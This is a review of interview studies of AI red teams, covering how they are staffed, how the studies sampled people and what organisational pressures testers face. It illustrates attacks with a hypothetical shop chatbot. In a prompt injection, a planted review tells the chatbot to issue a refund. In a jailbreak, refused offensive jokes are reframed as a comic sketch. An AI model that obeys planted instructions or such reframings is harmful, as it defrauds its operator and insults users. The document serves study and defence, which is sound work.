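# Interview studies of industry AI red teams: how they are staffed, what they test and what they find hard

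## What AI red teams do and why researchers interview them

AI red teaming is the practice of deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm, to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them or ordinary users run into them. The people who do this testing are red teamers, whatever their job title. Most of them now work on generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. Companies publish little about the work, so much of what outsiders know about its daily practice comes from researchers who interviewed red teamers.

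### From war games to chatbots

The US military coined the term "red team" for exercises in which some of its own people played the enemy. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term's formal use to the 1960s, when a red team modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union and a blue team represented the United States. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) gives a much older example of the idea, the thirteenth-century Catholic Church's "devil's advocate", who argued against candidates for sainthood.

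Computer security then borrowed the term. A security red team breaks into an organisation's systems, with permission, to show how a real intruder might steal data or halt operations, while the blue team builds and repairs the defences. Practitioners distinguish this from penetration testing, a narrower search for exploitable flaws in a given target. A red team examines staff and procedures as well as software, as Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues explain in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, so its findings can include a receptionist who lets strangers into the building.

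The same paper describes how red teaming came to include harmful content. Social media companies had spent the 2010s dealing with harassment, disinformation and extremism posted by their users, and had learned to treat these as risks alongside technical break-ins. Generative models produce content themselves, and one industry interviewee said his employer now needed a higher standard because the output "is [company] generated content". Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, and its remit grew to include offensive and false output. In 2022 several developers published their own methods: Google DeepMind used one language model to write test cases for another, OpenAI brought in outside experts to probe its image generator DALL·E 2, and Anthropic paid crowdworkers to provoke its chatbot and let them decide what counted as harmful.

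People were attacking language models before they agreed on what to call it. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who were doing so in the weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and asked them what they called the activity. Six said prompt engineering, four said red teaming and two said jailbreaking, while others offered alchemy, scrying and spellcasting. Less than a year after ChatGPT's release, an American executive order defined AI red teaming as a structured effort to find "flaws and vulnerabilities", such as discriminatory outputs. The order has since been rescinded, but the European Union's AI Act still requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to disclose what adversarial testing they do.

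The term "red teaming" now covers two kinds of work, and red teamers disagree about which is the real one. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), a contractor described simulating hackers to find bugs in networks and systems, while a risk-management expert compared the job to content moderation done in advance. A security practitioner told Singh and colleagues that his community sees testing for fairness or transparency as "not really red-teaming". The broad meaning is the useful one here because interviewees who do either kind of work call it red teaming.

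### One chatbot, two tests

In a hypothetical example, a shop puts a customer-service chatbot on its website. The shop rents a language model from a developer, writes a page of instructions telling it to be polite and to discuss only the shop's goods, and connects it to the product reviews, the order records and the refund system. The refund connection makes the chatbot an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through tools as well as producing text.

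A red team can test the model alone or the finished product. Either way, it needs a threat model, a statement of who might cause harm, how, to whom and with what result.

The threat model for the security test is a dishonest customer who gets refunds by planting text where the shop's chatbot will read it. The tester plays that customer and posts a product review containing a line that tells the chatbot to refund the reviewer's last order. The tester then asks the chatbot what people think of the product. The attack has worked if the chatbot issues the refund. This is a prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against the wishes of its user or developer. A team that tested only the model, without the shop's reviews and refund system, could learn at most that it tends to obey planted text. Whether that tendency costs anybody money depends on what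 the shop connected to the model.

For the content test, the tester imagines a bored visitor who wants a screenshot of the shop's chatbot mocking a religious group, which would insult the group and embarrass the shop. The tester asks for the jokes outright, and the chatbot refuses. The tester then asks for a comic sketch in which a rude character tells them. If the chatbot writes the jokes this time, the tester has found a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The tester could try the same request on the model alone, but the result might not carry over to the shop's chatbot, because the shop's instruction to stick to its own goods may make a refusal more likely and any filter it has added might catch the output.

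The blue team might then screen the chatbot's replies before customers see them, or require a person to approve refunds. In several of the organisations that Ren and colleagues studied, the same individuals or units both carried out attacks and proposed the repairs.

Testers usually try an attack more than once, and they often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have produced the unwanted behaviour. If the team posts 200 versions of the planted review and 14 of them trigger a refund, the rate is 14/200, or 7%. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, observe that most research on red teaming language models emphasises technical benchmarks and rates of this kind. The rate depends on which 200 versions the testers wrote and on who decided what counted as success. It also describes a single attempt, and a fraudster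 can make many. If attempts succeed independently of one another, the chance that at least one of 20 works is 1 − 0.93²⁰, or about 77%. Real attempts are rarely independent, but a persistent attacker may still succeed even when the rate per attempt is low.

Both of these tests assume an adversary, but a chatbot can do damage without one. In 2024, Air Canada was held liable for an incorrect claim made by its customer-support chatbot. Gillespie and colleagues cite the case to explain why business customers want chatbots that do not invent things. Methods inherited from the military and security fields are less help with this kind of failure. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues, "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users."

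### Why researchers have to ask

Outsiders can read what companies publish about how they test their models, but these accounts are patchy. Feffer and colleagues collected six public cases of red teaming, most of them run by companies, and found that only three came with specific examples of the harmful behaviour uncovered. In one of those three, the developer released all 38,961 attacks, while the other two gave only a selection. Organisations usually disclosed costs when they had paid crowdworkers and withheld them when they had used experts. Some of these omissions were defensible, since details of a weakness in a public model, or one that touches national security, could help an attacker. But companies still choose what to publish about their own tests, and they have no obvious motive to publish an exercise that went badly or that management ignored.

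It is also difficult to learn about red teaming without relying on the companies. Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024) describe the practice as "often rendered opaque by non-disclosure agreements" in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, a workshop proposal whose co-authors include Microsoft and OpenAI staff. Gillespie and colleagues argue that what little the public knows has come from Silicon Valley's promotional material. They work at Microsoft Research, which gives their complaint some weight, but they state that their essay doesn't draw on internal Microsoft information or any particular empirical study.

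Interviews can reveal some of what companies leave out of their announcements about red teaming. Researchers can promise anonymity and ask, for example, what happens to a report after the tester files it. But non-disclosure agreements still apply during an interview, so a red teamer who has signed one will presumably speak more freely about working conditions than about a particular flaw in an unreleased model.

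### How an interview study runs

Ren and colleagues followed the usual steps to recruit participants. They searched LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked the people they found to suggest others. This second step, called snowball sampling, is common in research on small or closed occupations that have no membership list. The researchers then screened candidates for people who dealt with harm to users. They turned away two who tested AI in textile factories, where a failure meant substandard cloth. Even before the interviews begin, such screening decisions determine what "red teaming" will mean in the findings.

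The interviews were semi-structured, meaning the researchers prepared questions but could reorder them, drop some or follow up on an interesting answer. They used the first two interviews to improve the wording and order of the questions. The remaining 15 lasted 26 to 102 minutes and averaged 46. The questions covered the participant's typical day, the harmful content they tested for, the automated tools they used, their dealings with other departments and the support they received.

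Most researchers analyse their interview transcripts with a form of thematic analysis, in which they label passages with short descriptions, called codes, and then group the codes into themes. One contractor told Ren and colleagues that managers had angrily halted his team's attacks because "They want the blue team to win." The researchers filed that passage under organisational factors. Two coders independently coded a first batch of transcripts and discussed their disagreements. The researchers ended with 266 codes in 31 categories, from which they drew their main themes, including organisational resistance and organisational inertia.

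That last step takes a good deal of judgement. Ren and colleagues adapted a framework from media studies that sorts influences on people's work by level, and kept the individual, organisational and technological levels. Another team using a different framework on the same transcripts might have written a paper about skills or pay.

Some researchers ask participants to show what they do as well as describe it. Inie and colleagues realised after their first interview that concrete examples made the conversation far more productive, so they asked later participants to share their screens and attack a model live. This lets researchers partly check what participants say about their own methods. It works better for people who tinker with public chatbots in their own time than for employees who test a confidential system.

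### What an interview can establish

Interviews are good evidence of what red teamers do and why, by their own account. One tester's detailed description is enough to show that a method exists, and Inie and colleagues note that even a method only one practitioner uses is "still a way that activity can be performed". A survey with a fixed list of answers might have missed it. They are careful to write about what participants *expressed*, because that is the only data they have. They concede, for instance, that people who attack models would be unlikely to admit to anything illegal.

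Interview studies can't establish how common a practice is. If ten of 17 interviewees describe a practice, it doesn't follow that 59% of red teamers share it, because the 17 were not chosen at random. Snowball sampling tends to bring in people who know one another and may share an outlook. Refusals also affect who is in the sample. Inie and colleagues approached twelve practitioners who were not men, and four agreed to talk. They stopped at 28 interviews partly because new ones no longer added much to their categories, which qualitative researchers call saturation. Saturation suggests that they had heard the main kinds of answer from the sort of people they reached, but it gives no information about proportions or about people they did not reach. For this reason, they mostly avoid giving numbers and use words with fixed meanings. "Most" means more than 14 of their 28 participants and "some"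 means four to six, so these words describe only the people interviewed, not the profession.

A survey that asks many respondents standard questions is better than interviews for measuring how common something is. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) reports one such survey, of machine-learning practitioners. A survey's percentages still generalize only to the extent that its respondents resemble the wider population.

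Interviews also cannot show that red teaming makes systems safer. A tester can truthfully report that she found a flaw and a colleague fixed it. To learn whether users came to less harm as a result, researchers would have to compare similar systems with and without the testing and follow what happened after release.

To keep interviewees anonymous, Singh and colleagues masked their employers, and Inie and colleagues listed job titles separately from participant numbers so that nobody could match the two. This protects people who might otherwise lose their jobs, but it also means that a reader usually cannot tell which company a complaint concerns or check it against anything the company has published.

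### The 2020 baseline

Researchers were interviewing companies about attacks on AI before chatbots made the subject popular. An early example is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), which *Machine Learning Security in Industry* describes as the first work on which of these attacks organisations fear in practice. The eight authors, all at Microsoft, spoke to 28 organisations. At each one they sought out the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, though in some small organisations one person did both jobs.

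Most of the organisations were unprepared to secure their machine-learning systems. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools. (The paper's introduction gives this as 25 out of 28, but the detailed findings and the table both have 22 of 25, with three government bodies abstaining.) Only five of the 28 reported working knowledge of the field, and six were ready to assign staff to it. One respondent called attacks on the organisation's models an "unknown unknown". Another, whose organisation rented its machine learning from a provider, expected the provider to handle robustness.

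When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten chose data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a system learns from. The researchers suspected that they chose it because they remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft suspended after users corrupted it in this way.

Siva Kumar and colleagues discuss red teaming in one paragraph of the paper. They recommend it as a way to estimate how likely an attack is, credit Facebook with the first AI red team and call the area unexplored for everyone else. That last claim seems inconsistent with the 2018 date that Singh and colleagues give for Microsoft's own team, perhaps because people used the label loosely at the time.

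The study is a baseline only for security failures caused by a malicious attacker, so its figures don't cover a chatbot that insults or misinforms a customer unprompted. It also reports that it included no startups, over-represented security-sensitive fields, and drew most of its organisations from the United States or Europe. Later work found similar gaps. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), which based its design partly on the 2020 interviews, cites a separate study of 72 participants by Boenisch and colleagues, who concluded that practitioners had low awareness of security and privacy threats because their employers put functionality first.

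## The studies and the people they reached

Five interview studies of AI red teaming reached 110 people in total, assuming nobody took part in more than one. The earliest, by Inie and colleagues, sought out the people most visibly breaking chatbots in public. Singh and colleagues interviewed a broader group of company staff, academics, officials and members of the public. Ren and colleagues asked what red teamers do all day and how their employers help or hinder them. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed people who work with red-teaming datasets, the collections of hostile prompts that testers run against a model.

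The newest study, *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. Ji and Shea-Blymyer interviewed practitioners about how they test and what goes into their reports. They presented the work as a poster at the 2026 hacker convention DEF CON 34.

| Study | Published | Interviews held | People | Country | Employers | Question | Analysis |
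|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inie and colleagues | Preprint 2023, journal 2025 | December 2022 to January 2023 | 28 | Not given | Technology firms, universities, some outside the field | What is this activity, and why and how do people do it? | Grounded theory |
| Singh and colleagues | 2025 | August 2023 to May 2024 | 26, plus observation of three public events | Not given | 9 industry only; the rest mixed, academic, government, nonprofit or public | How are people adapting red teaming to generative AI, and what is the public's part in it? | Grounded-theory coding |
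| Ren and colleagues | November 2025 | Not given | 17, including 2 pilots | China | 10 technology companies, 5 universities, 2 government projects | What does the daily work look like, and how do organisations shape it? | Thematic analysis |
| Alvarado Garcia and colleagues | April 2026 | Not given | 22 | Eight countries, 9 people in the US | Mostly universities; 3 from industry | How do people create and evaluate red-teaming datasets, and what support do they need? | Thematic analysis |
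| Ji and Shea-Blymyer | 2026, as a poster | Not given | 17 | Not given | Not given | How does testing practice affect reporting, and what stands in the way of a standard? | Thematic analysis |

In grounded theory, unlike thematic analysis, researchers start analysing after the first interview and use what they find to shape later interviews, aiming to build a theory of the activity. This suited Inie and colleagues because the activity they studied had no settled name yet.

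After coding three interviews, the two original researchers took the unusual step of inviting one of the interviewees to join them as an author, and he helped code other participants' transcripts. He was part of the community, which presumably helped him understand what people meant, but including him also gave one participant a say in how everyone's interviews were interpreted. The first author then coded the last 13 interviews alone.

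The two later teams that described their coding in detail divided the work more evenly. Singh and colleagues had a second team member do another round of coding on each transcript. In the dataset study, both interviewers attended all 22 interviews, built separate codebooks from the first few, merged them, and then each coded half the interviews.

### Fifteen people or seventeen

The abstract of *Organization Matters* mentions 17 red teamers "from various organizations". The methods section adds that all of them worked in China. Their location matters more for some findings than for others. One participant tested a chatbot against a list of sensitive words that government agencies had helped to compile, and a tester in Canada may never see such a list. But managers in any country could be unwilling to hear bad news before a launch.

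Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people, but they treated the first two interviews as pilots and report their counts out of the other 15. For example, twelve of the 15 worked mainly on models that generate text, and eight worked on image models. The reported age range of 20 to 35 and average of 26 also fit only the 15, because one pilot participant was 19 and the average over all 17 is about 25. The paper quotes neither pilot participant in its findings.

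A count of 11 in the paper therefore means 11 of 15 (73%), not 11 of the 17 given in the abstract (65%).

### How much of this is industry

Among the studies that give participants' employers, the Chinese one comes closest to being a study of industry, if "industry" means people who work on testing AI for a company, whether as staff or under contract. Six of its 15 main participants worked inside technology companies, and two worked for firms that other companies hire to do red teaming. Both pilot participants were also company red teamers, which makes ten of 17. The other seven were five university researchers and two people who worked on government projects.

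Of the six company insiders, three were internal red teamers, two were engineers who did red teaming on top of another job, and one was a product manager. Their companies' products included an online shop, a social media platform, a fashion app, a children's education service and a therapy chatbot. These companies are closer to the hypothetical shop with its chatbot than to a laboratory that trains large models.

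Ren and colleagues asked industry and academic participants the same questions so that they could compare the answers, but they don't always separate the two groups. Their discussion cites participant 5 as an example of how industry red teamers find weaknesses, although their table lists him as a university researcher. He may have worked with a company too, but it's worth checking the table before quoting the study on company practice.

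The dataset study's participants came mostly from academia. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students, and only three came from industry. The others included a postdoctoral researcher, an undergraduate and a high-school student. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues call all of them "AI practitioners", which is fair in that they do the work, but readers could take the term to mean company employees.

The researchers' search for participants made this likely. They looked for red-teaming datasets and papers on public platforms, mainly Hugging Face and Papers with Code, and listed 107 qualifying candidates. Of the projects behind that list, 39 came from academia alone, 34 from collaborations between academia and industry, 19 from industry alone and 15 from open-source communities. A company that keeps its test prompts private would never turn up in such a search. The researchers also left out projects on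 security exploits, code generation and models that handle more than text. Their study is therefore good evidence about how people make public test material for harmful text, but not necessarily about how company teams build their private material.

Singh and colleagues list nine of their 26 interviewees under industry alone. Including two people with experience in both government and industry raises the count to 11, and including three contracted red teamers raises it to 14. Not all of them were testers. One worked on ethics and policy for machine learning, and another was a responsible-AI specialist whose company had drafted him into red teaming. The sample also included six people who had taken part in public testing events, three of them community college students.

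Inie and colleagues name employers ranging from Microsoft and Scale AI to universities and "a weed farm", but they list employers separately from participant numbers, so readers cannot tell how many participants worked in industry. That count would be of little use anyway, because the researchers chose people for what they were posting online, regardless of their jobs. They report that formal red teams for language models barely existed at the time. In their abstract, Ji and Shea-Blymyer call all 17 of their interviewees practitioners, without saying what sector they came from.

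Published details link up to 27 of the 110 people, or about a quarter, to industry work on or around red teaming: ten from the Chinese study, three from the dataset study and up to 14 from Singh and colleagues. The true figure is probably higher, since this count includes nobody from the first or last study. But it is a small base for claims about an industry, and more than a third of it comes from one country.

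### Frontier laboratories

None of the published participant lists identifies anyone as a member of a frontier laboratory's red team. A frontier laboratory is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose models.

The 2022–23 interviews appear to come closest to reaching industry red teams, since some participants worked at Google and Microsoft. But a Google employee who jailbroke ChatGPT as a hobby would also have qualified for that study, and his interview would reveal little about how Google tests its models.

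Singh and colleagues are more likely to have interviewed people who had worked with a frontier laboratory. Their sample includes industry specialists in AI safety and a human-rights expert who had done contract work for many technology companies. At least one of them had probably worked with such a laboratory, but this is a guess because the researchers masked affiliations.

The other samples seem further from the leading firms. In the Chinese study, an e-commerce red teamer, speaking as an outsider, described Microsoft and Baidu as firms with the money and computing power to take security seriously, while companies trying to catch up mostly wanted to avoid mistakes. Two of the dataset makers had worked on red teaming during research internships, which could have been anywhere.

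Interview evidence on AI red teaming comes mainly from people outside the frontier laboratories who build products, write public test sets, take contracts or study the subject. Their accounts of their own work can be accurate and still be a poor guide to red teaming at a laboratory that has its own models, earlier access to them and more staff.

### Who agreed to talk

Only Alvarado Garcia and colleagues give enough detail to calculate an acceptance rate. They invited 76 people and 22 accepted. Three of the 16 industry practitioners accepted (19%), compared with 19 of the other 60 (32%). With numbers this small, the gap could easily be due to chance, but a lower rate in industry is what one would expect if employers discourage people from talking. The researchers also sent invitations in order of dataset popularity, starting with the datasets that had the most downloads, stars and citations,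 so people whose datasets few others use were less likely to be invited.

Singh and colleagues recruited their first interviewees through their own organisations: Data & Society, which studies the social effects of technology, and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, which maintains a database of AI failures. People in those networks may already believe that companies test too narrowly. The researchers say they wanted a range of people with a stake in the subject rather than a statistically representative sample, and the mix of sectors suggests they got that range. They paid interviewees $25 in gift cards per half-hour, which probably meant more to a college student than to a safety specialist at a technology company.

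The Chinese sample has a more awkward bias. More than half of its participants had under a year of red-teaming experience, and only two were women. Ren and colleagues argue that red teaming often falls to students, recent graduates and women who have little authority. Some participants describe their teams that way, which supports the argument. The youth of the sample is weaker evidence, because snowball sampling could have led the researchers from one young tester to the next.

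Seniority also affects whose version of events the reader gets. On organisational resistance, the researchers quote two contractors and an engineer at the fashion company, but no managers from the same projects. Those managers may have had good reasons to stop an exercise, or they might have confirmed everything the participants said. The participants' accounts of conflict are still worth knowing about, but they are weaker evidence of the managers' motives.

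### Memory and confidentiality

People tend to describe their past work as tidier than it was. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues took the most direct precaution against this. Before each interview, they read the participant's papers and the dataset's description page on Hugging Face, if there was one, and tailored their questions to that work. For instance, if a dataset left out a whole category of harm, the interviewer could ask why, instead of asking how the participant chooses categories in general.

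This is better than asking people to describe their methods from memory, but a published paper is a tidied account and may omit an approach that the team dropped after two months. The precaution also requires public documents, and an interviewer who speaks to a company red teamer usually has no test plan or report to consult.

The same researchers considered watching people at work but decided against it, partly because companies rarely let outsiders into confidential testing and academics tend to keep projects private until publication. They also wanted to know people's reasons, which an observer can't see. Singh and colleagues did observe three events: a public red-teaming exercise at DEF CON in August 2023, an expert-led test for election misinformation in January 2024, and a "purple-teaming" event (named for red and blue teams working together) in Tulsa, Oklahoma, that February. At these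 events, the researchers could compare what people said with what they did, but only in settings that organisers had opened to observers. The live demonstrations in the study by Inie and colleagues had a similar strength and restriction.

Ren and colleagues asked participants to describe a typical day and give examples, but they don't report checking the answers against documents or observation. Each account of management cutting an exercise short relies on one person's memory. They quote everyone in English but don't say which language the interviews were in. If they translated the interviews from Chinese, some of the more striking phrases are partly the translator's wording. By contrast, the dataset study reports 19 interviews in English, two in Chinese and one in Spanish.

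The dataset makers could discuss their work more freely than company employees because they had already published it, but they were also easier to identify. They came from a list of 107 public projects, and the paper gives each person's country, role and specialty. A doctoral student who expects colleagues to recognise them might soften criticism of a supervisor. Singh and colleagues let participants choose whether to be named, and four appear under their real names, including one from industry.

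### How old the interviews are

Red teaming changes quickly, and academic publishing is slow. The paper by Inie and colleagues appeared in a journal about two years after their last interview, though a preprint was available within a year. Singh and colleagues count 26 interviews, but their participant table shows 26 people, three of whom gave two interviews each. Twenty-five of them gave their first interview between August and December 2023, and the other, a participant in the Tulsa event, gave theirs in May 2024.

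The American executive order on AI was issued during those months, on 30 October 2023. It required developers of foundation models to red-team them and share the results. Sixteen people were first interviewed before the order and ten after it, so a remark about what the government expects of companies could mean different things depending on when it was made.

The other interview dates have to be inferred. The journal received the Chinese study in October 2024, so the interviews presumably took place before then, more than a year before publication. One of the dataset makers told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that the field was about a year and a half old, counting from ChatGPT's launch at the end of 2022. That would put his interview around the middle of 2024, or somewhat later if his estimate was rough, since he had also entered a red-teaming competition that year. Their paper came out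 in April 2026. The interviews by Ji and Shea-Blymyer may be more recent, but their abstract gives no date.

Most of this evidence therefore probably dates from 2024 or earlier, when testers mainly worked on systems that answered questions or made pictures. Ji and Shea-Blymyer write that the practice is now adapting to agents, whose greater autonomy makes them harder to evaluate. Testers who had worked only on chatbots can't say much about testing systems that take actions, such as issuing refunds.

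Inie and colleagues argue that their study remains relevant because it deals with how people think when they attack a model, which changes more slowly than the models do. This is plausible for curiosity and for the habit of trying a refused request from another angle, but less convincing for anything that depends on the state of the tools or the size of the teams. If a contractor complained in 2024 that his boss wanted the defenders to win, someone in a similar job could well have the same complaint today. But if he said that automated testing tools weren't good enough to use, he may since have changed his mind.

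## Staffing the team: employees, contractors, experts and users

The interviews in China are the best source on how organisations staff their red teams, because Ren and colleagues recorded each participant's role and, where applicable, team size. Their 17 participants, including the two pilot participants, held six kinds of role.

| Role | People | Team sizes they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated internal red teamer | 5 | 8, 8, 10, 15, 50 |
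| Engineer who also does red teaming | 3 | 4, 10, 20–30 |
| Product manager with testing duties | 1 | Not applicable |
| Red teamer at an outsourcing firm | 2 | 6; the other varied by project |
| Outside domain expert | 1 | 10 |
| University researcher | 5 | 7–8, 8, 10; two not applicable |

Ten of the 13 people who gave a number worked in teams of ten or fewer. The largest figure, 50, is doubtful because the man who gave it, participant 10, also said in his interview, "Our team has four members." He monitored an AI system that wrote comments under users' posts on a social media platform, and may have counted a whole department in one answer and his own group in the other. Ren and colleagues don't explain the difference, but elsewhere they report that his share of the team's keyword list was a quarter, which fits a team of four. If his team did have four members, the largest team is the one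 of 20 to 30 people at the therapy-chatbot company. The engineer who gave that figure did red teaming on top of another job, so it may include colleagues who rarely tested anything.

### Full-time testers and people with another job

Participant 9, a dedicated red teamer at a technology company, described a day mostly taken up by red teaming. He read about new models and threats, designed tests with his colleagues, set up a testing environment and ran simulated attacks. Then he analysed the results, wrote a report and sent suggestions to the departments concerned. Someone who does this every day can keep up with new attacks and learn who in the company can fix which problems. But a full-time job can still be narrow. Participant 10 was also a dedicated red teamer, and he and his colleagues discussed only the keywords on their list.

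A company that can't justify a full-time red-teaming post may give the testing to its engineers. Participant 11 worked on an app that lets people try on clothes and make-up virtually. Her team monitored data and tested performance, and each day they also divided up the parts of the app to attack. They simulated crowds of users flooding the system with commands and trick questions, and ran the app on a weak network connection. Unlike a tester who sees only the chat window, engineers like her can trace a failure to the component that caused it and say how to fix it.

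Much of this is ordinary quality testing, though. Testing an app on a weak connection doesn't involve an attacker, and the team was partly trying to meet Apple's standards for release on the App Store. An engineer may also find it hard to attack her own work, since she knows how people are supposed to use it and will have to fix any problems she finds.

The only product manager in the sample, participant 6, worked on an AI system for schoolchildren. He wanted his team to look for misleading answers as well as obviously dangerous ones, and called such content "not good" because "harmful" seemed the wrong word. A security specialist might not have reported a misleading answer, but it matters to a child who believes it. Product managers usually have to release a product on time, though, which gives them a reason to want testers to find few faults. Ren and colleagues don't report that participant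 6 felt this conflict.

### Contractors and recruited attackers

Companies outsource two different jobs, one of which is the bulk sorting of harmful output. Participant 3, who worked for an online shop, said that generative models produce far more material than a company's own staff can review, so companies hire "a massive, third-party team contracted solely for compliance review". These workers mostly label content and don't devise attacks.

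The other job is specialist attack work, which participants 7 and 8 did for clients. Participant 8 was on a team of six that tested weather-prediction software. The team found a way into the system behind it and paused the sensors linked to the AI. Testers who only typed questions into the product would not have found this. A specialist firm can also reuse techniques across clients, and its staff had no part in the design decisions they are criticising.

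Contractors still depend on their clients, however. Participant 8 planned his tests with clients, and Ren and colleagues say that clients' priorities often limit what contractors may test. These two also faced pressure despite being outsiders, as both described leaders who wanted the defenders to win. A contractor may notice a bad design more easily than an employee would, but may be no more able to insist on changing it.

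Participant 7's company also recruited some of its attackers from among users. It looked for aggressive users, whom he called "high-quality users", and placed them among the professional red teamers to cause disruption. He said that attacks on generative AI often need large volumes of input, so the company was training people for this purpose. Ren and colleagues find the idea promising because earlier research on responsible AI has often assumed that users mean well.

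Aggressive users can show a company how people like them behave, but they are less likely to reveal what happens to someone who trusts the system. Participant 7's team learned from a survey that elderly people who had received false information from an AI weather or disaster alert were unlikely to trust the technology again. No recruited attacker would have discovered this, because the damage came from how people felt after the failure. Recruits chosen for their aggression and trained to attack also may not stay representative of other users for long.

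Few of the other participants had direct contact with users. Participant 15, a university researcher, said he tried to imagine the user's point of view when he wrote his questions. Participants gave vague answers when interviewers asked whom they were protecting. One said "only consumers", and another said people who easily believe others.

### Domain experts and the therapy app

The fullest account of working with outside experts comes from participant 14, an engineer who helped build and test an AI therapy agent. His company invited psychologists to guide the model's training, and they also took part in the mock-up and testing. They knew which questions a clinician would ask, and he had no complaint about the standard questionnaires they used. The company also worked with counselling institutions. When someone trying out the system showed signs of distress, the team offered to meet in person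 and arranged for a counsellor to follow up.

The psychologists were less able to predict how people would react when a machine asked the questions. Users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI system gave them a psychological questionnaire. They were also impatient, and long assessments made some of them anxious or unwilling to continue. The company shortened the questionnaires. Participant 14 said the psychologists could offer suggestions but were "not familiar with how the underlying logic and algorithms work for generative AI".

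Ren and colleagues take this as evidence that expertise in conventional therapy doesn't carry over easily to AI therapy. That seems right, but they heard only the engineer's side. A psychologist might reply that a shorter questionnaire is worse at spotting people in danger, and that impatience is a poor reason to drop a question. The case also doesn't show that the company would have done better without experts. It needed psychologists to say what a dangerous situation looks like, and it needed users because only they could show how they would respond to the product.

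Some organisations bring in experts but give them few decisions to make. Participant 13, a specialist in risk and crisis management, wrote prompts to test whether a chatbot would produce words on the government's list of sensitive words. Many people without his background could have done this. Ren and colleagues cite research by Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan, who found that AI projects often confine domain experts to collecting data and give them little say in the design.

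Microsoft's AI red team uses experts when its own members can't tell whether an answer is dangerous. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) write in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that the team has used specialists in several operations, and that they are needed most in fields such as medicine, cybersecurity and chemical or biological weapons. For example, it takes a chemist to judge whether instructions for making a chemical weapon would work, whereas almost anyone can recognise an explicit sexual image.

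The team has also been working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testing how chatbots treat people in distress. The guidelines describe the scenario, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and sort the possible harm to the user by severity. Testers then play the part of, for instance, someone who has lost a loved one or who intends to harm themselves. This avoids experimenting on people in real distress. But even with the experts' help, testers could miss how a person in that state would actually take the reply, as the psychologists at the therapy company did.

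### Why small, junior teams lose arguments

A red team can find a flaw by itself, but it usually has to persuade other people to fix it. Suppose an intern at the hypothetical shop shows that the chatbot will issue a refund if someone plants an instruction to do so in a review. The safest fix is to have a person approve every refund, which costs money and delays the launch. A senior engineer replies that no real customer would try this. The intern may be right, but has no authority to delay the launch and may have left before anyone decides what to do.

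Two of the teams in the Chinese study were in roughly this position. In a government project that participant 7 described, six junior red teamers faced a blue team of seventeen senior engineers. Participant 4's red team, at a government research institute, had only four members, all part-time interns. Participant 7 said that blue-team members usually outnumbered the red team in internal product tests, and that this put his side under "significant (social) pressure". His boss also hinted that the red team should go easier on the defenders. Drawing on cases like these, Ren and colleagues argue that the work falls to people with little authority, who may also end up with its most disturbing material, as women did at one company.

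The head counts are weaker evidence than the difference in rank. The seventeen senior engineers would probably have won most arguments with the six juniors even if the two teams had been the same size. Repairing a system also usually takes more people than breaking it, because engineers may need a month to remove a fault that a tester found in an afternoon, so a ratio of nearly three defenders to each attacker could be reasonable. This is also the only project for which Ren and colleagues give numbers for both sides, so their statement that blue teams are usually larger depends heavily on participant 7.

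A small red team can sometimes gain influence without growing. Participant 7 said his team began using ChatGPT to rewrite pieces of misinformation into many versions, which gave it far more material for attacks. The red team then started leading the exercises that the blue team had led before. This is his own account of his team's success, but it suggests that the team's standing depended partly on what it could produce.

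Microsoft describes a similar division of labour, but its red team has much more authority. Bullwinkel and colleagues state that the red team only identifies risks, while the product teams have the resources to deal with them. By October 2024 the red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products, so the people building those products must have greatly outnumbered it. (The paper has 26 authors, including senior executives, but doesn't give the team's size.) On the Microsoft Research podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*, the host introduces Tori Westerhoff as a principal director whose red-team operations directly inform the company's top executives. If a product team dismissed one of her findings, she could presumably take it to someone more senior, which would be much harder for four part-time interns.

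Westerhoff's career also shows that a red team can recruit from outside computer security. She studied cognitive neuroscience, then worked as a national security consultant and as a strategist in virtual and augmented reality. She says neuroscience drew her to red teaming, because manipulating a chatbot resembles the social engineering that con artists use on people. The team grew out of Microsoft's existing red-teaming work and at first looked mainly for traditional security flaws and ways to fool older kinds of machine learning. It has since added its own research function.

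The people who run the arrangement are describing how it is meant to work. One of Microsoft's testers, interviewed anonymously, might reveal that product managers ignore reports or that executives never read them, or might equally confirm everything Westerhoff says.

### Do insiders attack too predictably?

Ren and colleagues use the term "organizational inertia" for cases in which a red team finds few risks because of how the organisation works, not because the system is safe. They attribute this mainly to the red teamers' familiarity with the system. Participant 5 argued that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for bugs in that training, "getting into their defense trap and being less creative". At the hypothetical shop, a tester who has heard the engineers worry about rude comic sketches might spend a week testing variations of them, while an outsider might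 ask for the jokes in Portuguese on the first day.

It is plausible that inside knowledge makes red teamers less inventive, but the evidence is thin. Participant 5 is listed as a university researcher, so he may have been describing other people's habits. None of the company red teamers whom Ren and colleagues quote reports becoming less inventive because of inside knowledge. To find out, researchers would need to have two similar teams test the same system, with the developers briefing only one, and compare what each team found.

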